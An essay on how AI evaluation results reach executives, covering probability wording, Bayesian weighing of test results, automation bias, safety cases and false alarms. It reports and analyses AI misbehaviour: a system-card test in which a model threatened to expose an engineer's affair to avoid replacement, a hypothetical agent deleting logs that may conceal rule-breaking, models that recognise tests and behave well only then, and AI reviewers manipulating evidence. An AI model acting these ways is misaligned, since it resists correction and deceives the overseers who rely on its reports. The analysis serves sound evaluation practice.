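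Writing down a probability is a different task from reading one. In a second experiment, respondents judged the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, including one about whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Those who answered in percentages expressed more unjustified certainty than those who chose from seven phrases, especially if their judgment was poor. This would be a reason to let weak forecasters use words.

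A larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), has since cast doubt on that result. It collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were badly overconfident, and using verbal terms instead of numbers for a random subset of the answers made no meaningful difference. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence significantly. The survey measured quick intuitions, so an analyst who has spent a week reading transcripts may do better.

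These results matter more for the judgements in an AI report than for its counts. The accuracy of a count such as "3 of 200" doesn't depend on how well the tester judges probabilities. "We are 90% sure that the two unexplained deletions were housekeeping" is a judgement of the kind the officials got wrong. Readers should be able to tell which numbers are counts and which are judgements, because both look equally exact.

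Analysts may also leave out a range for fear of looking unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all. Participants read news-style texts that gave figures on subjects such as immigration alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range lowered their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while the verbal statements lowered it more.

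The experiments dealt with uncertainty about present facts, and a deletion rate is such a fact. They suggest that reporting "1.5% (95% interval 0.3% to 4.3%)" would reduce trust in the tester only slightly, and probably less than "about 1.5%, though there is some uncertainty" would. However, the participants were members of the public with no decision to make, and an executive under pressure to launch might use the range as a reason to dismiss the result.

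### Rates, counts and single cases

A count of people or events can alarm readers more than the equivalent percentage. In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When told that "20 out of every 100 patients" like him would commit a violent act, 41% refused, compared with 21% when told he had a "20% chance" of doing so. Their jobs included similar decisions, which makes the result more relevant to AI companies than most laboratory work. The researchers attribute the difference to a count bringing to mind actual violent patients, while a percentage stays abstract.

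The size of the group can also distort comparisons. In *When a 12.86% Mortality is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Kimihiko Yamagishi found that students rated a cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100. If an AI report gives the old model's deletions as "3 of 200" and the new model's as "12 of 1,000", readers could make the same error and judge the new model worse because 12 is larger than 3, even though its rate is lower (1.2% against 1.5%).

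Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that readers who are uncomfortable with numbers find "3 out of 10" easier to understand than "30%". Either format influences the reader, so the obvious compromise is to give both: "3 of 200 runs (1.5%), or about 150 a day if customers run the agent 10,000 times a day and the rate holds." The last condition is important because the daily figure is a projection from the observed 3 of 200.

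Telling readers that a case is unusual may not stop them from generalizing from it. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980), in *Insensitivity to sample bias*, showed students a videotaped interview with a man who posed as a prison guard and came across as either humane or brutal. The researchers told some viewers he was typical of guards, told others he was highly unusual, and told the rest nothing. The interview changed what viewers thought of prison guards in general, and being told how typical he was made little difference. One alarming transcript in a red-team report could have the same effect on a board, even if it is labelled "unrepresentative example".

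A meta-analysis in health communication by Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistical evidence influenced people's beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. If the same holds for AI findings, a table of results might do more to inform a board about a risk, while a transcript might do more to prompt it to act.

Transcripts are also evidence, as the one with the nearly full disk shows. Leaving them out to keep the report sober would remove the best clue to the cause of the deletions. A better safeguard is to say how the writer chose the example (the first one found, one drawn at random, or the worst of 200) and to include the harmless deletion as well as an unexplained one.

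### A card or a full report

In the email experiment by Bogucka and colleagues, the two supermarket systems were a facial-recognition checkout and a licence-plate camera. Each participant wrote about one system using a one-page card and about the other using a full report, which contained the same kinds of information in longer prose. The card used phrases of about 8 to 11 words, placed each risk beside its mitigation, and had a grid showing which groups the risks affected.

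Emails written from the card scored higher than those written from the report in every group, including the compliance experts. Developers averaged 3.53 out of 5 with the card and 2.17 with the report, and members of the public averaged 2.92 and 1.91. Developers also made more separate arguments with the card (3.53 on average against 2.61), but the difference among compliance experts was small (3.26 against 2.95).

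The scoring may have favoured the card, because full marks required varied arguments on matters such as risks, data, benefits and mitigations, which are also the card's headings. Someone who worked through the card box by box would have met much of the standard without thinking hard about the system. But covering the main considerations is part of giving good advice, and those who read the report often failed to do it with much the same material.

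Bogucka and colleagues cite studies in which the colour red significantly increased perceived risk, and others in which people found it hard to say whether orange or yellow meant greater danger. Two board members may therefore interpret a "medium" rating in a traffic-light scheme differently.

*Evaluation Cards* interviewed 12 people about what they needed as readers. They included evaluators at companies, staff who run tests for governments, an assistant to a European politician and the policy head of a non-profit. All the policy interviewees said that policy readers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical detail. *Evaluation Cards* therefore shows the same record in two modes. The research mode lists each missing setting and each difference in set-up. The summary mode, which readers see first, has three fixed fields for each benchmark: what it measures,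 the main caveat, and whom it is intended for. When the temperature setting is missing, the research mode lists it as missing, while the summary mode displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Interviewees liked the result, and one called the time it saved "huge". But the researchers recruited them through their own networks and have not yet run a systematic usability test. That the interviewees liked the summary is also weak evidence that they understood it.

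Short documents can leave out the conditions on which a finding depends. The headline "Medium" for GPT-4o's persuasion risk, for example, hid a low rating for voice. Some people who used the impact card worried about such omissions. A developer suspected that something was missing from the big picture, and a compliance expert preferred the report because its detail allowed a thorough analysis. Bogucka and colleagues don't think cards can replace reports when someone needs comprehensive evidence for a claim.

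Readers can miss a condition buried in a long document just as they would if a short one left it out. Many have criticised the engineers' charts before the 1986 Challenger launch for this. Stating a caveat usually takes one line, but choosing which caveat to state is harder, and a layout with a single space for the "main caveat" forces that choice. For the log deletions, the candidates include that only one type of server was involved, that it is unknown whether the agent recognised the test, and that the finished product has a second copy of the logs.

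A workable rule is to keep a condition in the summary if learning about it later would make a reader want to change the decision. If an executive is deciding on release, the summary should mention the second copy, because it may make the deletions harmless. The random seed can go in the appendix. ODNI similarly requires intelligence products to open with a clear main message, but also to state any assumption the argument depends on and what follows if that assumption is wrong.

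Readers can also mistake a tidy summary for a sound evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high score for complete documentation as if it showed that the test was good. It therefore assigns no letter grades or pass marks, though it acknowledges that it can't fully prevent the misreading.

### Describing what a model "wants"

The best-known dispute over wording concerns a test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and was told to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Emails it could read implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared the model's values, the model threatened in 84% of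 runs to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system did not share its values.

Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. According to the system card, the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when they were available. The system card also describes such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit". The 84% blackmail rate and the word "rare" can both be accurate, because the rate applies to one contrived scenario and "rare" is a judgement about everything Anthropic tried. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", left out that the behaviour occurred in a contrived scenario.

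"Blackmail" is a reasonable word for what the model did, since anyone can check the email for a threat and a demand. "To preserve itself" adds a motive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, several of them researchers at AISI, argues that research on AI scheming often attributes motives too quickly. The paper compares the field with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Enthusiastic researchers reported striking individual exchanges as evidence of language. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed videotapes of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs imitated or responded to a teacher's prompts.

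Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, tests without proper control conditions, weak theory, and language that attributes human mental states to models. Parts of this criticism could apply to the blackmail result. The prompt emphasized the model's goals, and the emails supplied both a threat to the model and material for blackmail, much as a story would. A model trained on human writing may have continued the story the way such stories usually go.

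However, there are good arguments for keeping the intentional words. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals is justified when this predicts the system's behavior better than other available descriptions do. On this view, "scheming" is acceptable if it correctly predicts that a model will behave well under observation and find another route when someone blocks the first. Readers who need to guard against that pattern would not learn about it from a phrase such as "produced a non-compliant output".

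The harm also may not depend on the motive. In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) prefer to describe chatbots as playing characters, but they warn that a system playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much damage as a person who really had one. Learning that the sender was only playing a part does little to help an engineer who receives a blackmail email. Readers should therefore take "it was role play" as a claim about what caused the behaviour, not about how dangerous it is.

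Better tests could resolve some of this disagreement. If a motive explains the behaviour, changing the motive should change how often the behaviour occurs. The Claude Opus 4 test included one such comparison. Blackmail became more common when the replacement model had different values, which is some evidence for describing the behaviour in terms of goals. The high rate when the values were the same is harder to explain this way, unless the supposed goal is simply to continue operating. For the log-deleting agent, the tester could run the maintenance job once with logs that record the agent breaking a rule and once with logs that record nothing unusual. If deletions rose only in the first case, "the model removes evidence of its actions" would start to be a fair description.

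For now, evaluation reports could follow ODNI's rule for intelligence analysts, who must separate information from the judgements they draw from it and assess plausible alternative explanations. For example, a report could say that an agent deleted three logs, that one deletion made room on a full disk, and that the other two could have been either concealment or housekeeping.

It is unclear how strongly words that imply intent affect decision-makers. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products in either humanlike or plain language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with humanlike descriptions. But the humanlike wording described abilities that a customer might welcome. "Scheming" and "blackmail" are accusations, so they may well have a stronger effect.

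### One finding in three wordings

Suppose an analyst has one short entry to report the blackmail test to an executive. The analyst might first write, "Claude Opus 4 resorts to blackmail to avoid replacement." This wording makes the finding sound like a settled trait of the model, so the natural responses are to stop the release or, if the executive finds the idea far-fetched, to ignore it. Neither response leads to a question about the product, because the entry includes no permission the company could remove or situation it could retest.

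A second version would read, "In a fictional scenario that allowed only blackmail or acceptance, the model threatened to expose an engineer's affair in 84% of runs." This is much closer to the evidence. Readers can see that the right question is whether customers will ever create such a situation, but the sentence doesn't include the information they need to answer it. A busy executive may see "fictional" and move on, while a reader who skips the first half of the sentence may take 84% for the model's usual rate.

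A third version connects the result to a decision the executive can make: "With access to email, damaging information about an employee and news of its own replacement, the model usually threatened that employee when the test left it no other way to object (84% of runs). We don't know how often customers' systems will combine these conditions. The risk is greatest where the model can send messages without a person's approval." After reading this, the executive could restrict one permission or ask for a test in which the model has other options. This version is longer, and its last sentence is the analyst's inference, not something the test measured. An executive who disagrees with that inference can still see the result it came from.

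## When readers give a test result more weight than it can bear

The weight a test result deserves depends on how likely the problem was before the test, how often the test catches it, and how often the test flags a model that doesn't have it. If a report gives only "no concerning behaviour found", the executive has to guess all three.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of models like the one under test have a dangerous tendency. The test catches 70% of the models that have it and falsely flags 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

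| | Test raises an alarm | Test is clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tendency | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The chance that the model has the tendency is 30/840, or about 3.6%, after a clear result and 70/160, or about 44%, after an alarm. A clear result therefore leaves about a third of the original 10% risk, and an alarm is still slightly more likely to be false than real.

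Bayes' theorem gives the same answers in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | dangerous) / P(result | sound)

The odds before the test are 1 to 9. An alarm multiplies them by 0.7/0.1 = 7, and a clear result multiplies them by 0.3/0.9, or one third.

A model may recognise the test and behave well during it, as GPT-5.5 may have done in some of Apollo Research's tests. If this lowers detection to 20%, then 80 of the 100 dangerous models get a clear result, and the chance that a model with a clear result is dangerous is 80/890, or about 9%. The executive has learned almost nothing from the test, although the sentence in the report would be the same.

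The difference can change the decision. Suppose holding the model back for more work would cost the company $5 million and prevent any harm, while releasing a model with the tendency would cost $100 million. Holding it back is worthwhile if the chance of the tendency is above 5/100, or 5%. The executive should therefore release the model at 3.6% and hold it back at 9%.

Passing several tests is less reassuring if the tests share a weakness. Five independent clear results from the original test would lower the chance of the tendency to about 0.05%. If the model recognises all five tests and each catches only 20% of cases, the chance falls only to about 5.8%. Even that figure assumes that each test misses cases independently of the others. If the same models pass every time, the later clear results add no information beyond the first.

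The 10% starting figure is a judgement based on earlier models and on what analysts know about the training. Two careful readers who start from 2% and 20% will reach about 0.7% and 7.7% after the same clear result, so they may reasonably disagree about the release. Analysts can estimate the detection rate more directly by training a model to have the tendency and seeing how often the test finds it, though a deliberately trained tendency may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

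### Over-reliance on automated aids

Much of the evidence that people overtrust test results comes from research on automated aids, such as cockpit alarms and diagnostic software. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on these aids "misuse" and neglect of useful ones "disuse". Over-reliance is also known as automation bias, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two errors it produces. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and an error of commission when they follow its wrong advice. Suppose a report doesn't mention log files because nobody tested whether the agent alters them. An executive who concludes from this that the agent leaves them alone makes an error of omission.

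In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their explanation was that people direct their limited attention away from whatever the aid monitors. They also concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, so a board of experienced directors may not be immune. A 2012 review of clinical decision support by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

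The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that automation bias also occurs in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reports that the evidence on time pressure is ambiguous, so it is unclear whether a rushed launch would make the bias worse.

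*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), however, cites a 2025 systematic review in which people under-relied on AI more often than they over-relied on it. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, people missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from the AI, while it misled them in 1.7%. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people reviewed AI-suggested labels, their attitudes toward AI predicted their performance better than their demographic characteristics did.

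A company could check whether its own readers over-rely on reports. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. Members of a release committee could write down their view before opening the report, and later compare it with their decision and with what happened. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to commit to a view first also reduces over-reliance. A committee member has less evidence beforehand than a pathologist looking at a slide, but can still write down a starting probability, which the Bayesian calculation needs anyway.

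Most of this research concerns aids that give advice on a series of cases for which the researchers know the correct answers, whereas a release decision happens once. The studies make it plausible that executives rely too heavily on test results, but they can't show how common this is.

### Stated accuracy

A performance figure can change how people treat identical output. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people recruited online to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. The researchers showed everyone the same model predictions. They told some participants that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and gave others no accuracy figure.

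People followed the model more often when they believed it was 90% or 95% accurate than when they had a lower figure or none. The effect was modest, with stated accuracy explaining about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. That share fell to about 1.4% after people learned that the model had got 80% of the first twenty cases right. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference, though the stakes of a product launch are much higher.

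The stated accuracies were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models that achieved them on a larger set of daters. But the four models made the same predictions on the forty cases in the experiment, so participants gave weight to a figure that couldn't distinguish one model from another on those cases. An executive could do the same with an accuracy that analysts measured on a test server very unlike a customer's server.

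Experience can correct the error. In a second experiment, after people saw the model get only 55% right, whether they had first read a figure of 60% or 90% no longer made a significant difference. But an executive usually has to decide on a release before such experience is available, and a problem the test missed may take months to appear.

Other work from the same period suggests that people respond to the mere presence of a number. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They trusted the model's predictions more when told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on this task, than when told nothing about its accuracy. Explaining the 50% as a frequency removed nearly all of that effect. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that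 a model's stated and observed accuracy generally influenced people more than the confidence it displayed. A headline figure in an AI report may similarly outweigh a caution attached to a particular result.

Explaining a test result more clearly may not stop readers from giving it too much weight. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar analogies to make accuracy figures easier to understand. The analogies could improve understanding but did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately. An executive might likewise explain a 70% detection rate correctly and still treat a test that finds no problems as proof of safety.

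### Certification labels

Labels reduce a whole assessment to one mark, so they are probably especially easy to read too much into. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland about AI in everyday uses, such as choosing music, and serious ones, such as medical diagnosis. When people learned that the system had a certification label, their average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 out of 100 for the serious uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the everyday ones.

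The label's 35 criteria covered security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, but not how accurate the AI was. Some of the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed this and worried that a label without accuracy measures could produce "blind trust". For example, a patient might trust a diagnosis more because the provider encrypts its data, even though encryption doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

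In a newer study, *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through a financial adviser. Three groups had an automated adviser and were told either nothing about its quality, that a reliable agency had certified it, or that mathematical methods had formally verified that it would respect their preferences. A fourth group had a human adviser. The type of assurance hardly affected trust, but news that the investment had succeeded or failed affected it substantially.

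The studies' designs may explain part of the disagreement. Scharowski and colleagues asked the same people twice, before and after showing them the label, so participants could easily guess that the second rating should be higher. Tausch and colleagues compared separate groups. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which reviews the mixed evidence on labels, offers another possible explanation. Labels may help most with systems people find moderately trustworthy, and do little for those they already trust or distrust strongly.

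The result for formal verification isn't reassuring either, because a proof covers every possible input for the property it concerns, while a certificate usually rests on checks of procedures and samples. Readers who respond to both in the same way aren't weighing the evidence, even if they don't trust either too much. AISI avoids one source of confusion by refusing to act as a certifier, but a company can still summarize a limited external test with a phrase such as "independently evaluated".

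### Telling people where a system fails

More specific information can improve decisions. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) with 225 people, who classified hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. One group worked alone, and a second had help from an AI they believed was 90% accurate. A third group had the same AI and also saw a short description whenever a case belonged to a type the AI often got wrong, for example, that it was only 20% accurate on that type.

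In each set of 30 cases, the simulated AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, two of the five in one difficult group, and one of the five in the other. People who saw the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, which people could already classify with about 90% accuracy. The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell them apart unaided, did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and recovered when a description warned them about the AI's errors.

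Despite the improvement, overall accuracy with descriptions was not significantly higher than with the AI alone in any of the tasks. On the fake reviews, the descriptions didn't improve performance on the difficult cases, probably because people who knew the AI was likely to be wrong still couldn't tell whether a review was fake. Warning an executive that an agent may delete logs has the same weakness if the report gives no way to detect or prevent the deletions.

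Part of the gain in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment came from an unintended effect, which was that people relied more on the AI in cases that carried no warning. This helped because the AI was accurate in those cases, but the same effect could do harm in an AI test report. A list of three known failures may lead readers to trust everything the list leaves out, including behaviour nobody tested. The report should therefore separate "we tested this and found no problem" from "we didn't test this".

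The descriptions changed what people did without significantly changing how much they said they trusted the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement methods, also distinguishes stated trust from actual reliance. A company that asks its directors whether they trust safety reports will learn little about how well the directors use them.

### When a safety document becomes a formality

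A document can also mislead when its writers never seriously considered an unfavourable conclusion. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, which the Ministry of Defence had accepted the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that competent work on the safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

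According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. If writers would call an aircraft safe whatever they found, a favourable verdict is equally likely for dangerous and sound aircraft. In the terms of the Bayesian example, that verdict multiplies the odds by 1, so it should not change the reader's estimate of the risk.

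In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote that asking engineers to argue that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She proposed that they try to show it is unsafe instead.

Defenders of safety cases reply that better ones avoid this problem. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep them, but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask writers to record "defeaters", which are specific reasons the argument might fail, and to answer each one. For the log-deleting agent, one defeater would be that a customer's server differs from the test server, and another would be that the agent recognised the test.

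This reply is partly convincing, because a better format would show readers the hazards left open. But the Nimrod's writers and reviewers already had procedures to follow, and a company under pressure to launch could fill in a list of defeaters as mechanically as any other form. The argument for better safety cases also rests mostly on engineering judgement, with little direct comparison of accident rates. Readers can ask whether a safety document has ever delayed or changed a release. If none has, they have reason to suspect that a favourable conclusion was certain from the start.

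The warning is relevant to AI companies because they are adopting such documents quickly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that emerging safety practices for advanced AI often depart from established risk management and may undermine it.

Older evidence on ordinary model documentation shows form-filling in practice. Model cards are short descriptions that developers post with their models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards that were on the website Hugging Face in October 2022. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, about 85% appeared to be template text from automatic tools.

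Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models but showed no clear change for the other 26, perhaps because of a public holiday. If the rise was real, some users may have found what they needed in the cards, while others may have taken a well-filled page as a sign of quality. Download counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

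### Alarming results

Giving an alarm too much weight is as much an error as giving too much weight to a result that finds no problem. In the opening example, an alarm left a 44% chance that the model had the dangerous tendency. If only 1% of such models had the tendency, the same alarm would leave a chance of about 6.6%. A reader who treats the alarm as proof in either case overlooks the fact that most such alarms are false.

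An executive who inflates the probability of harm because the harm would be severe counts the severity twice, since the threshold for acting already reflects it. In the example, the threshold for holding the model back was only 5% because a harmful release would be twenty times as bad as a delay.

Giving a test result too much weight can lead to the wrong response even when caution is right. Suppose cancelling the model would cost $60 million. At a 44% chance of a $100 million harm, cancelling would avoid an expected loss of about $44 million, so it wouldn't be worth it, but a $5 million delay would. An executive who took the alarm as certain would cancel. The delay allows a second test, and if that test is equally good and independent, a second alarm would raise the chance of harm to about 84%, which would justify cancelling. A clear result would lower it to about 21%, which would justify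 more work.

The more tests analysts run, the more likely a sound model is to fail at least one. With 20 independent tests, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance is 88% (1 − 0.9^20). Red-teamers keep searching until something fails, so a single failure they find is good evidence that the failure is possible but weak evidence that it is common. Reports should therefore give the number of tests and attempts next to the worst result.

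An exaggerated alarm can also weaken later tests. If a company responds by retraining the model until it passes, the model may learn to pass that particular test while keeping the tendency. The passing result would then look like a success but deserve less weight than the one in the opening example.

### Reports that AI systems draft or analyse

AI systems now help analyse the evidence, for instance by labelling transcripts or judging whether an attack succeeded. Some of this is unavoidable, because no team of people can read every action of thousands of agents. But it adds another way to miss a finding. Suppose the test in the opening example depends on an AI reviewer that overlooks a quarter of the real signs of the tendency. Detection falls from 70% to 52.5%, and a clear result leaves a 5.5% chance that the model has the tendency, just above the 5% threshold for holding it back.

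Fluent writing makes such losses harder to notice. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people with fluent help from a language model felt they understood a subject well but learned the least. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* adds that these models write in the same voice about every subject, so a reader without specialist knowledge can't easily tell where an answer is weak. An AI-written summary of a red-team report might replace "two deletions unexplained" with the smoother "deletions consistent with routine housekeeping".

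AI reviewers may also rely too much on tools. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that search software for security flaws defer too much to an automated scanner when it reports no flaws. It also tests remedies similar to those tried with people, including independent verification and having the model commit to a judgement before it sees the scanner's result. If the model defers to the scanner, a clear result from both may be little stronger evidence than a clear result from the scanner alone.

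Deliberate manipulation would be more serious than careless review. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July considers a stage when AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be very capable of deception. It recommends that analysts then hold assessments of the threats from AI to very high standards of evidence and carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

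This advice is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following on its own. Its own plan for the same stage includes collecting logs of all critical development work and using AI to analyse them for threats, including concerning behaviour by AI systems. The two are compatible, since AI analysis could catch things that people would miss, but the company's executives, who approve its risk reports, would depend partly on systems like those being assessed. Anthropic also plans to test its auditing methods using red-teaming and studies of its models' internal workings, and to have outside experts review its reports.

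In the Bayesian example, if dangerous models could remove every sign of their tendency from the evidence, all 100 would pass, along with 810 of the 900 sound ones. The chance that a model that passed was dangerous would then be 100/910, or about 11%, slightly higher than the 10% before the test.

People can guard against this by keeping the raw transcripts where the tested model can't alter them and reading a random sample of the ones the AI reviewer cleared. If they read 60 and find no missed problems, the upper limit on the share of cleared transcripts with a visible problem is about 5%, by the rule of three. This check would catch a reviewer that is often careless, but probably not one that hides only the few transcripts that matter.

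## Why warnings fail to change decisions

An executive can understand a warning, believe it and still launch on schedule. Sometimes that is the right choice, because the evidence is weak or the drawbacks of acting outweigh the benefits. When the executive should have acted, the remedy depends on why they didn't. Someone who has heard too many false alarms needs different help from someone who has watched a fault recur for years without harm, or someone who never received the warning. The best evidence on these causes comes from weather forecasting, medicine, spaceflight and airport security.

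### Repeated false alarms

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Forecasters have long worried about a "cry-wolf effect", in which people stop taking shelter because earlier warnings were false. Simmons and Sutter looked for this effect in casualty records from 1986 to 2004 (*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, 2009). Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

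In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done when they heard a tornado warning, which casualty records don't show. They asked within a month of each event. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or any other protective action. But residents had little idea how common false alarms were. Almost 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and those ratings didn't predict whether they acted. A rate that people don't notice seems unlikely to discourage them, so some other difference between the counties may be responsible. Trainor and colleagues also urge significant caution about the result.

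Other surveys have found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed about 4,100 people in the southeastern states for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. But an effect would be hard to detect in this region, because nearly nine in ten warnings there were false on average, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning was false. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a Japanese study of 419 residents during a 2023 tropical storm, also found that believing false alarms were frequent had no significant effect on protective action.

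Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students manage a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computer aid advised each student when to salt. LeClerc varied how likely a freeze had to be before the aid advised salting, and gave some students the probability of a freeze along with the advice.

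The table shows the trade-off for each threshold. A compliance score of 1.00 means students made the same decisions as people who received no advice, and a higher score means they followed the advice more.

| Aid advises salting at | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes missed | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
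| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students complied least when the aid warned of a freeze almost every night and when it warned so rarely that it missed most freezes. Raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms and added 4 misses, but made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. This explains why researchers can cite the study both for and against a cry wolf effect. Lim and colleagues list it among the studies that suggest no effect, while LeClerc, who found an effect over the whole range of thresholds, presents his results as the first evidence of one in a controlled setting. The share of warnings that were false also varied little, from 53% to 68% across conditions.

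A larger experiment, *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), varied the errors more widely. In it, 2,000 people in the United Kingdom decided over ten rounds how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. In one group, false alarms made up about 48% of the forecasts in the first nine rounds, compared with 13% in a group with accurate forecasts. When a warning came in the last round, the group that had seen more false alarms offered 305 points on average, about 8% less than the 330 offered by the group with accurate forecasts. The difference was 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small.

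The effect was small but lasting. False alarms in the first three rounds reduced payments in the tenth round about as much as recent false alarms did. If an AI evaluation team raises several weak alarms in its first months, decision-makers may therefore take its later warnings less seriously for some time.

The effects are much larger when people can't check an alarm. In the first experiment in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), students ran a simulated chemical plant and had to respond to a warning light without seeing the data behind it. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were genuine, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms. In a second experiment, people could compare the alarm with the raw data, which greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect. Being able to check helped even when it took more effort,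 though having more tasks at the same time affected the result.

Ignoring the light was partly rational. If only 30% of alarms are genuine and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, a person who ignores them all is right 70% of the time. That strategy fails when a missed problem does far more harm than a false alarm, as it may with an AI system. An executive who receives a red rating without transcripts is in much the same position as the students in the first experiment.

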